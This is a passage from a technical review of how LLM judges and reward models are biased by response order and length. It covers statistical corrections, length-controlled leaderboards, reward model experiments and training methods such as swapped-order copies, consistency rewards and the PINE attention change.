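Bugakova and colleagues ran two tests on search results where the right answer was known in advance. In the first, workers compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should win. FactorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model both ranked Google higher however many left-biased workers the team added, but only factorBT's result was stable. In the second, Google received a slightly altered query, so Yandex should win. The team added workers who always chose the left page and others who always chose Yandex. FactorBT got the right answer, but so did CrowdBT, an older model that estimates each worker's reliability and has no position term. CrowdBT even looked more stable, which they say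 needs further study.

### Ties and rater error

*BayesJudge* extends the position model to judges who can call a tie and people who make mistakes. Each pair has a preference θ and a tendency to tie τ. An LLM judge with position coefficient β gives its three possible verdicts probabilities in proportion to

e^(θ + β) for i, e^τ for a tie, and e^(−θ − β) for j

when i comes first. The sign of β reverses when i comes second. The log-odds of i against j are 2θ + 2β or 2θ − 2β, so Δ is 2θ and b is 2β.

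With τ = 0, the running example becomes:

| Display | i wins | Tie | j wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| i first | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |
| i second | 24.0% | 32.4% | 43.7% |

The ratio of wins in each row still gives log-odds of 1.4 and −0.6. The judge calls slightly more ties when i comes second, because quality and position then favor different responses.

If the interface forces a choice, the share of ties cannot be recovered. *BayesJudge* proves this by showing that any forced-choice result is consistent with different shares of ties. If the data show only how the decided verdicts split, a result of 60% for i and 40% for j could come from a pair with no ties, or from one where 30% of verdicts favor i, 20% favor j and 50% are ties. The problem remains if raters guess when they see no difference. A 60% share for i could then mean that 60% prefer i, or that 40% do and another 40% see no difference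 and split their guesses evenly.

In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, the error in τ was about ten times as large with forced choices as with a tie option. A developer who wants to distinguish close calls from real disagreement therefore has to offer ties when collecting the labels. Forcing a choice can also create a position effect, because people who see no difference may pick the first response to get on with the task.

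*BayesJudge* estimates a table of error rates for each human rater, such as how often that person reports a tie when the underlying verdict favors response i. It has no position term for human raters, so if response i always came first, a rater's bias towards the first position would look like a tendency to report i.

The researchers tested the full model on simulated labels from two people and two LLM judges, one unbiased and one that favored the first slot. The estimates of β were 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for the other. Removing the position terms reduced the average log-probability of held-out labels by 0.54, while removing the estimates of human error reduced it by only 0.03. The position terms mattered more partly because the researchers had given one judge a very large position effect.

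On real summaries from SummEval, the combined model predicted experts' labels with 65.3% accuracy, up from 43.7% without the LLM judge, but its accuracy on crowdworkers' labels fell from 68.9% to 42.3%. Even after correction for position, the judge's labels moved the shared verdicts towards those of the experts.

### Checking whether b is constant

Close pairs flip more often even if b is constant, so a high flip rate among them doesn't show that b is larger there. A better check is to group pairs by how close they are and estimate b from the flipped pairs in each group. If b is constant, the estimates should be the same in every group.

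The table compares a constant b of 1 with the worker who, 30% of the time, ignores the content and picks the first response.

| Gap Δ | Flips, constant b | b estimated from flips | Flips, careless worker | b estimated from flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58.8% | 1.00 | 53.5% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 29.1% | 1.00 | 40.3% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 1.00 | 31.7% | 1.79 |

Flips become less common in both cases, but the careless worker's estimated b nearly triples. An estimate that rises with the gap therefore suggests inattention, while one that falls suggests that position matters more when the choice is hard. The developer should estimate the gap from other evidence, such as a second judge's scores, because grouping pairs by the same labels that reveal the flips would bias the comparison.

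To test whether b varies by task, a developer can fit a separate b for code, prose and other categories, and see whether this predicts held-out labels better than a single b. Mattos and Ramos's software compares models in this way. With about 600 flipped pairs in each of two categories, split between the slots as in the running example, the difference between their estimates would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18. That would easily reveal a change as large as the one between Claude Haiku 4.5's two published estimates, but would not reliably reveal a difference of 0.1.

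Cai and colleagues provide formal tests of whether a judge's b is zero and whether two judges have the same b. Their margins of error allow for correlation between a judge's verdicts on the same two chatbots. In their simulations, margins calculated as if every verdict were independent became too narrow as the data grew.

A constant b can still be useful when the true effect varies. In another simulation, Cai and colleagues let each judge's position effect differ from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, but fitted one b per judge. DIAL's agreement with the true ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but was still better than the 0.89 from human comparisons alone. However, the variation was random, so it didn't consistently favor any item.

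A developer who finds real variation in the position effect can replace b with a small function of anything that stays the same when the responses swap places, such as the prompt, the rater or the combined length of the two responses. The function shouldn't depend on whether the longer response came first, because it could then absorb the raters' preference for longer responses.

Effects that differ between responses are the hardest to detect. Butler and Whelan describe a model that handles differing home advantages in sports by treating each team as two competitors, one at home and one away. For preference labels, each response would have one score for the first slot and another for the second. Showing a single pair in both orders isn't enough to identify these scores, because the comparisons don't link a response's first-slot score to its second-slot score. The scores can be identified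 with three responses to the same prompt if the developer shows all three pairs in both orders.

Even then, the labels don't determine which response is better once position is removed. In the earlier example, response i is worse by 0.2 but gains 1.5 from coming first, while response j gains only 0.5. Comparing their second-slot scores puts j ahead by 0.2, comparing their first-slot scores puts i ahead by 0.8, and averaging the two slots puts i ahead by 0.3. Someone has to choose which comparison to use. If b were constant, all three would agree.

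Butler and Whelan note that a single home advantage for all teams often fits sports results, but that there may be too few games to reveal differences between teams. The same caution applies to preference data, where most responses appear only once. A developer can collect a few hundred prompts with three responses each, label every pair in both orders, and check whether some kinds of response gain more than others from appearing first.

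## Why length needs a different correction

Swapping two responses leaves the longer one longer, so a rater who likes length leans toward the same response in both orders. Write θ for a response's quality, x for its length, and c for the log-odds that a rater adds for each unit of extra length. The log-odds that response i beats response j are then

(θ_i − θ_j) + c(x_i − x_j) + b when i is first,

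(θ_i − θ_j) + c(x_i − x_j) − b when i is second.

Averaging the two lines removes b, so the order-free gap Δ is the quality gap plus the length term.

Xu and colleagues tried the usual remedy for position bias, judging in both orders and taking a majority vote, on judges that also favored longer answers. In each pool of Moon overviews, some answers had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after every statement. Across five judges, a plain ranking found 61% of the five best answers on average, and the position remedy also found 61%. Subtracting the part of each score associated with the extra clauses raised this to 85%.

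### How often the longer response wins

On the same pairs in *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and LLM judges chose it 64.9% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than people did. For overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but judges picked the longer response 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. By criterion, judges' preference for the longer response exceeded people's most for naturalness (6.5 points) and least for relevance (1.4 points).

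Other recent human data show a weaker preference for longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone was a poor predictor of which response people chose.

When AI judges disagree with people, they often prefer the longer answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, examined 419 pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o picked the longer answer where people had preferred a concise one. In medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for position and for which model wrote the answer. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, or 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations.

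The pairwise format itself seems to increase the bias toward longer answers. In *The Comparative Trap* (2025), Jeong, Park and colleagues found that judges favored verbose answers more strongly when comparing two responses than when scoring each one alone.

None of these figures measures how much of the preference is a mistake, because longer responses often contain more information. Early work tended to ignore this. For example, Koo and colleagues assumed that an unbiased judge would pick the longer and the shorter response equally often.

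LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs for which people have established the better answer, shows why an even split is the wrong standard. On Neighbor, one of the subsets containing worse answers designed to look attractive, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. The judge therefore chose the longer answer far too often, even though the even-split standard would suggest that it prefers short answers. On the Natural subset, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 55% of the time and the longer answer was better 56% of the time, which leaves no sign of a bias.

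### Holding the content fixed

A cleaner test compares two versions of one answer. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same statements with and without empty clauses, and it chose the elaborated version every time. Adding obvious filler, however, made an answer lose, so the judge was responding to the appearance of substance rather than the number of words.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating a response three times or padding it with broad, unrelated details lowered its win rate below 50%. Asking the model for a more detailed response raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. They conclude that length helps mainly by adding information.

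Among the fifteen judges in Xu and colleagues' study, cheap models had the strongest preference for elaboration. The estimated c was +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, +1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the terse versions, with a c of −0.50. The estimate was only +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet both clearly favor the first slot. A judge can therefore have a large position effect even if it barely rewards empty elaboration.

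These estimates are easier to interpret than most because the researchers assigned the clauses almost independently of quality. In ordinary preference data, nobody controls which responses are long.

### How reward models and trained systems absorb it

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) documented that learned rewards rise with response length and that models trained on them become more verbose. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model, can also make models more verbose.

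Later leaderboard results hinted at this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected an automatic ranking of chatbots for length, and open-source models trained with RLHF fell the most. Hu and colleagues measured models' win rates before and after DPO, once against reference answers of fixed length and once against references about as long as the model's own answer. DPO improved the win rate in both cases, but by less when the lengths matched.

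Newer reward models can err in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on grade-school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

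An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, could barely tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer once that answer was padded. But several state-of-the-art models picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

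Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each model's internal activations that separates padded correct answers from concise ones. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions to new math problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Another approach is to change the training pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, padded rejected responses and trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response over the padded ones. This reduced disagreement with human majorities on the length test by 3.4 percentage points. The same treatment slightly increased disagreement for list formatting and flattery, which the models had not favored more than people did.

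Penalizing length during training can replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training, so the penalty caused the shift.

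Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are correlated in the data, so a model that can no longer gain reward from one learns to use the other. A test on a fixed set of responses misses this shift because it appears only in what the newly trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference learning, and none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

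### Why more comparisons do not help

All these corrections require at least a rough estimate of how much of the preference for longer responses is mistaken. Xu and colleagues prove that pairwise labels alone cannot provide this estimate if each response has its own free quality score.

In the running example, Δ is 0.4 and b is 1. If response i is one unit longer than response j, two very different accounts predict the same labels.

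| | Length has no effect | Length adds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of i (length 1) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Quality of j (length 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Length coefficient c | 0 | 0.6 |
| Position effect b | 1 | 1 |
| i wins when first | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| i wins when second | 35.4% | 35.4% |

In the first account, response i is better. In the second it is worse, and wins only because it is longer.

The general proof takes one line. Pick any number δ, add δx to every response's quality, and subtract δ from c. The log-odds for any pair, leaving out b, become

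(θ_i + δx_i) − (θ_j + δx_j) + (c − δ)(x_i − x_j) = θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j).

The δ terms cancel in every comparison. In the table, setting δ = −0.6 turns the first account into the second. Adding more responses, repeating comparisons or showing both orders does not prevent the cancellation. The position effect avoids this problem because it changes sign when the order is reversed.

Xu and colleagues tested this on real verdicts. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted all the quality scores each time, and measured how much the log-likelihood fell, in nats. A difference of 1 nat means that one fit makes the data about 2.7 times as probable as another. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold did not change it. They note that statisticians have long known of closely related problems, and that their contribution is to show that this one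 governs the correction of LLM judges.

Software will still print an estimate of c, because most fits include a prior that favors small values, and that prior determines the estimate. Taking the gap of 0.4 as known, and with Xu and colleagues' usual settings, the formula attributes 0.33 of it to length and 0.07 to quality. With a tighter prior on c, it attributes 0.13 to length and 0.27 to quality. Neither split is based on evidence about length. The formula assumes that quality and length are unrelated and attributes to length any part of the apparent quality that correlates with it.

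A neural reward model has the same difficulty, even though it has no free score for each response. Adding a length term to the training loss doesn't isolate the effect, because the network can compute length from the text. It can raise every reward in proportion to length while the separate term falls by the same amount. The position term avoids this because the network's input doesn't include the slot.

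### What the assumption costs when it is wrong

The correction works well if quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built their Moon pools to meet this condition, and the correction raised top-5 recall (the share of the five best answers that the ranking recovered) for every judge that strongly favored elaboration.

| Judge | c | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
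| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The same correction lowered top-k recall from 0.52 to 0.43 on SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher. It also lowered recall from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar, a set of prompts with seven ranked answers each. The Nectar result is weaker evidence that longer answers were better, because the rankings came from GPT-4, which ranks detailed answers higher.

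In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length grew. It became a loss at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on how strongly the judge favored length and on the number of items. A developer cannot determine this correlation from the comparisons, because they don't show how much of the judge's preference is due to quality and how much is due to length.

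### One score for each model

Leaderboards avoid the proof by giving up the free score for each response. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has an LLM judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fit the log-odds that model m wins as

(θ_m − θ_base) + φ tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_base)γ.

Here θ is a single quality score for the whole model, d is the length difference between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the length coefficient. The tanh curve flattens, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After the fit, the length term is set to zero and the predicted win probabilities are averaged.

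The data can now identify the length effect φ because the length difference varies between prompts while each model's score stays fixed. Suppose model M's answers are one unit longer than N's on half of the prompts and equally long on the rest. M's log-odds of winning are 0.8 on the first half and 0.5 on the second. With one score per model, φ must be 0.3 and M's advantage 0.5. But this assumes that M's answers are no better, relative to N's, when they are longer. If M writes more on the prompts it knows more about, the 0.3 includes a real difference in quality, which the correction removes.

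The method made the benchmark much harder to game. Before the correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters also like length, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that people may favor surface features in general. Closer agreement with these voters shows that length had influenced the judge more than it influences people, but the corrected score may still depend on length.

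A developer could also exploit the correction by shortening answers wherever the model did badly, so that the fit would attribute the losses to brevity and compensate for them. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalize large values of φ, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model first.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies the same idea to human votes under the name style control. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site extends its Bradley-Terry ranking to account for additional features. As in AlpacaEval, each model has one score, so a style effect can be estimated as long as each model's style varies from prompt to prompt. If one model always used bullet points and another never did, their votes alone could not show whether people liked the bullet points or the model.

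A reward model cannot borrow this solution directly, because its purpose is to tell good responses from bad ones by the same model.

### A few trusted labels

Labels from a source without the judge's preference for length can show whether that preference is a mistake. Xu and colleagues used the known correct answers in LLMBar to fit a correction for length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct answers rose from 0.58 to 0.86 on the Neighbor set and from 0.63 to 0.80 on another adversarial set, but barely changed on the Natural set, from 0.94 to 0.93. The result shows that the judge's preference for length was a mistake on the adversarial pairs, but fitting the correction required the correct answers.

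A developer with only a few trusted labels can at least decide whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues propose a gate that applies it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested the gate on 60 pools with five judges and drew 100 sets of trusted labels for each pool.

With 10 or more labels, the gate never switched the correction on in pools where length was a real sign of quality, though given the number of pools, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 6%. The gate needed more labels to switch on a useful correction. With 40 labels, it did so in 59% of the pools where length was misleading. Average recall in those pools reached 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been on. The 40 labels cost about $0.14 per pool, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts, but a developer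 can reuse the decision for similar pools.

The gate relies on labels from trusted raters. If those raters also favor padding, a correction that removes this bias will lower agreement with their labels, and the gate will leave the correction off. The gate's result also applies to a new pool only if length and quality are related in the same way there.

### The same content at two lengths

Another remedy is to separate length from quality by writing a terse and a verbose version of each answer, which the developer assumes are equally good. When a judge compares the two versions, the quality terms cancel, and the log-odds that the verbose version wins are c + b when it comes first and c − b when it comes second.

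Suppose the verbose version wins 78.6% of the time when it is shown first and 33.2% when it is shown second. The log-odds are 1.3 and −0.7, so c is 0.3 and b is 1. If length has the same effect in the running example, 0.3 of the 0.4 gap comes from length and 0.1 from quality.

Xu and colleagues collected such pairs from four judges and analyzed the verdicts twice, first with a separate quality score for each version and then with one score for both. The table shows how much evidence the verdicts provided about c, measured as the range of the best log-likelihood over values of c within 1 of the estimate.

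| Base contents, each in two versions | Separate scores | Shared score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

A difference of 172.7 nats means one value of c makes the verdicts about 10^75 times as probable as another. Since the verdicts in the two columns are identical, all this evidence depends on the assumption that the two versions are equally good. If the verbose version is better by 0.2, the estimate of c will be too high by 0.2, however many pairs the developer collects.

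A developer could use this to train a reward model without rewriting the whole dataset. They would first estimate c from a few hundred rewritten responses of the kind the model will score. They would then add c times the length difference to the training loss and hold c fixed, so that training cannot change c to offset the network's own reward for length.

### When length is a reason to prefer a response

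Under Bernheim and Rangel's delegation test, position is attributed to the rating procedure but length is not, because the person who receives a response receives all of it. Extra length can help that person when it adds an example, a caveat or a missing step, and is a drawback when it only takes longer to read. A correct estimate of c therefore doesn't determine how much of it to remove.

Fein and colleagues aim to remove the effect of length on reward only when answers are equally correct, so that padding alone cannot make a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one. This goal is easy to apply to math problems. But for a request such as "Explain how vaccines work", one of two equally correct answers can still be too short, and a rater who prefers the longer one may be right.

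Hu and colleagues separate a response's information from its "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length. Their tests show that judges reward information, but they don't show that readers want as much of it as judges do. With GPT-4 as the judge, a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. Some of that gain may come from detail that a person in a hurry would rather skip.

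### Whether two versions ever have the same content

Rewriting an answer at a different length almost always changes something else. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat verbosity as a superficial feature, and found that reward models and LLM judges chose the more verbose of two versions 60.1% of the time. But in their example, the longer version also adds substance. In the short version, regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging and cycling as examples, a duration of 30 minutes a day and a link between stress and cortisol. It also weakens the claim from "improves" to "may experience enhanced". A rater could therefore have good reasons to prefer either version.

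*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. The researchers found that language models asked to change one feature of a text also correct typos and tidy the style, so a rewrite may score higher than the original for reasons unrelated to that feature. To measure the effect of length, they therefore have a model shorten a long response and then lengthen the result, and they compare the two rewrites. Both versions have been tidied by the model, so the general improvements should cancel out.

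In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with single rewrites made the first letter seem to affect the reward, while comparing two rewrites correctly showed almost no effect. When they applied the second method to real reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. They suggest that the length bias reported for these models may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons.

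The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length. Lengthening a response tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them, so the long rewrite usually contains more information than the short one, and the estimate includes the value of that information. Reber and colleagues accept that the quality of a rewrite is ultimately a matter of judgment.

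Xu and colleagues' empty clauses come closer to changing only length, because they leave the number of true and false statements the same. But a reader might still take an authoritative tone as a sign that the writer is sure of the facts. A developer who builds paired versions can ask a few people whether they learn anything from the longer version that they don't learn from the shorter one, and discard the pairs where they do.

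## Building judges and reward models that ignore order

A reward model that scores each response separately cannot favor one because of its position, since its input never includes both. A model that takes both responses as input, as an LLM judge does, can favor a position even if its training labels were perfectly balanced, so the two kinds of model need different safeguards against position bias.

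### Scoring responses alone or together

A model that scores each response separately gives i and j the same scores, r_i and r_j, in either order. Swapping the responses turns r_i − r_j into r_j − r_i, so the predicted probability that the first response is preferred changes from p to 1 − p. *RewardUQ* (2026) derives this property from the definition of a preference, and Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model imposes it as a hard constraint.

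Such a model can still learn from distorted labels. If response i always came first in the running example, the reward model would produce the inflated gap of 1.4 in both orders. A swap test on the finished reward model would not detect the position effect, so the developer has to look for it in the labels.

A joint model's score doesn't necessarily change sign when the responses are swapped. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several joint models in both orders. On one set of instruction-following pairs, RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. At least 46.2% of its verdicts must have changed, and its average accuracy of 52.7% is barely above chance. *AesRM* (2026) reports that swapping the two videos in a pair changed UniRM's preference for 29.9% of pairs on one video benchmark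 and 10.4% on another.

Joint models also need more computation. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA estimate that a model that scores one response needs about as much as generating a single token takes, while a joint model that explains its choice can need to generate hundreds of tokens. On RewardBench, their best joint model scored 90.0 and their best single-response model scored 94.1. They suspect that the joint task is harder because it implicitly involves scoring both responses and comparing the scores.

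Reading both responses together can help a judge when the difference is subtle. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, gave models 250 pairs of mathematical proofs, one correct and one incorrect in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 77.4% of the time when it saw both, averaged over the two orders, but 70.1% when it scored them separately. Part of this gap may come from ties, which counted as errors when the model scored the proofs separately.

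### Training on both orders

A developer can train a joint model on each pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label changed to match, so "Response 1 is better" becomes "Response 2 is better". Each slot then holds the winning response equally often, so favoring either slot makes the model's predictions worse. This doubles the number of training examples but adds no computation when the model is in use.

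Wang and colleagues tested these swapped copies on joint models trained with HelpSteer2-Preference. The models wrote a justification and then named the better response.

| RewardBench score | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With swapped copies | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Without swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

Each row of the published table removes one ingredient from the full version, which scores 88.1. The removals are not cumulative, although the table lists them one below another. The paper reports a 1.3-point benefit from swapping, which is the difference between 88.1 and the 86.8 scored without swapped copies. The row above that one, which trains on one justification per pair instead of up to three, scores 86.1. If the removals were cumulative, taking out the swapped copies would have raised the score from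 86.1 to 86.8.

The gain came almost entirely from Chat-Hard, while the chat and reasoning scores fell slightly. Wang and colleagues think swapping helped by reducing the position effect, but they don't report flip rates. The extra training examples could have helped for other reasons.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did measure flips in *J1*. They trained Llama models to reason about two responses before choosing one, and compared training on one random order per pair with training on both orders. On PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers, the smaller model's flip rate was 36.7% with one order and 36.8% with both, and its accuracy rose by less than one point. On JudgeBench, the flip rate fell from 32.9% to 27.7%, but with only 350 pairs in the test, that is a drop of about 18 pairs.

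The small effect makes sense because randomizing the order already removes the average link between slot and label. Swapped copies should help more when the original data are unbalanced.

### Rewarding consistent verdicts

A developer can also reward the judge directly for reaching the right verdict in both orders. J1 does this with reinforcement learning, in which the judge produces several verdicts for each input and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. This requires knowing which response is better, so Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 pairs constructed to have one worse response. In the math pairs, the worse response reached a wrong answer. In the others, it answered an altered version of the user's request.

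The consistency reward works in three steps:

1. Put both orders of a pair in the same training batch.
2. Have the judge reason and give a verdict for each order.
3. Give a reward of 1 if both verdicts are correct, and 0 otherwise.

The ordinary reward gives 1 for each correct verdict, so a judge that always picks the first slot averages one half, the same as a judge that flips a coin. The consistency rule requires correct verdicts in both orders, so the coin-flipper averages one quarter and the judge that always picks the first slot gets nothing. The rule requires correctness because a reward for consistency alone would be just as high for a judge that always chose the worse response as for one that always chose the better response.

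The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness.

| Training | Right, original order | Right, swapped order | Right in both | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The consistency reward cut flips by 8.1 points, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 58.8% to 58.3%. The share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, while the share it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share it got right in neither rose by 5.8.

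On JudgeBench, the same reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4% and lowered the share of flips from 27.7% to 26.0%. The extra computation is needed only in training, since the trained judge needs to see each pair in only one order. Model size mattered more than the choice of reward. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders with the ordinary reward flipped on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and was right in both orders on 61.2%.

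Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge on the same pairs to score each response alone from 0 to 10. It was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. The joint judge's 43.9% isn't directly comparable, because it counts only pairs the judge got right in both orders. If a coin flip broke the ties, the single-response judge would be right 58.5% of the time, almost exactly the joint judge's accuracy in one order. Scoring responses alone removed the dependence on order without visibly reducing accuracy.

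Reinforcement learning can also reduce a judge's average preference for one position without an explicit consistency reward. The joint reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) initially favored the second response. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the first response moved toward 50%, but it still varied between batches until the team added a weighting to counter position bias. A judge can reach a 50% share and still change individual verdicts when the responses are swapped.

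*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages. The judge first learns from examples that include explicit scoring criteria. It then trains with DPO on pairs of judgments, where the preferred judgment ignores features such as order, length and formatting, and the rejected one is biased by them. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to make the judge's choices between two answers agree with the scores it gives them separately.

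"Consistency" therefore means something different in FairJudge than in J1. The 8-billion-parameter FairJudge model gave scores that matched its choices in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the model it started from. A judge could pass this test with the responses in one order and still change its choice when the order is swapped. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the model's choice changes after a swap, so the effect of their training on position bias remains unknown.

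FairJudge's agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the DPO stage, which targets position bias along with other biases, agreement was 75.7%. That stage therefore accounts for at most about one point of the improvement, and better handling of order can explain only part of that point.

### Subtracting the two orders

Training can reduce a joint model's position effect but cannot guarantee that it is gone. A developer can get a guarantee by judging in both orders and keeping only the content part of the scores, as in the split used to measure b. If g(A, B) is the model's score in favor of A when A comes first, this combined score is

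½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)].

Swapping A and B only changes its sign. Kirin applied this subtraction to an evaluator after training it.

A developer can also build the subtraction into training by putting the combined score into the usual loss:

−ln σ(½[g(chosen, rejected) − g(rejected, chosen)]).

The subtraction cancels any constant position bias in g before the loss is computed, so the bias affects neither predictions nor training. But the subtraction does not remove position effects in the labels. The combined score cannot represent these effects, so the model learns them as differences in quality, as an ordinary reward model does. The developer still needs balanced labels or a position term in the loss.

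Judging each pair in both orders takes two model runs per comparison. Comparing eight responses in all possible pairs therefore takes 56 runs, while scoring them separately takes eight.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cheaper design called the General Preference Model. It converts each response into a list of numbers once and then compares the lists with a formula that changes sign when the responses swap places. With two numbers per response, one such formula is

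score of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

This design can also represent preferences that go in a circle. If X is (1, 0), Y is (−1, 1) and Z is (0, −1), then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 1. A model that gives each response a single score cannot produce this result.

*Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) tested the value of this flexibility on artificial data. A model of the form f(x, x′) − f(x′, x) predicted the preferences accurately, while a model with separate scores failed when circular preferences were strong. The gap shrank as these preferences weakened. A joint model is therefore worth the extra computation only if real preferences depart enough from a single ranking, or if reading the responses together improves accuracy.

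### Changing how the model reads the responses

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position effects to two parts of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, and a step called attention gives each token information from other tokens.

Two parts of the model make it sensitive to the order of the responses. The first is causal attention, which lets a token draw only on tokens before it, so the model can use the first response when processing the second but not the reverse. The second is position encoding, which gives the model each token's position. The most common kind, rotary position embedding, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. The model's other main operations treat a token the same wherever it appears.

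Causal attention and position encoding seem to favor opposite ends of the text. In one experiment, the researchers put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. When they blocked attention between documents, Llama 3 8B generally did better with the answer near the end, which they attribute to position encoding. By comparing this result with ordinary attention, they infer that causal attention favors earlier text. They present this as a hypothesis, but it could help explain why some judges favor the first response and others the second.

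Their remedy, called PINE, changes the computation without retraining the model:

1. Let the two responses draw on each other in both directions, while keeping the normal word order within each response.
2. When processing a response, treat it as the last one, whichever slot it was in.
3. When processing the text after both responses, including the verdict, measure how much attention each response receives without position encoding. Treat the one that receives more as closer.
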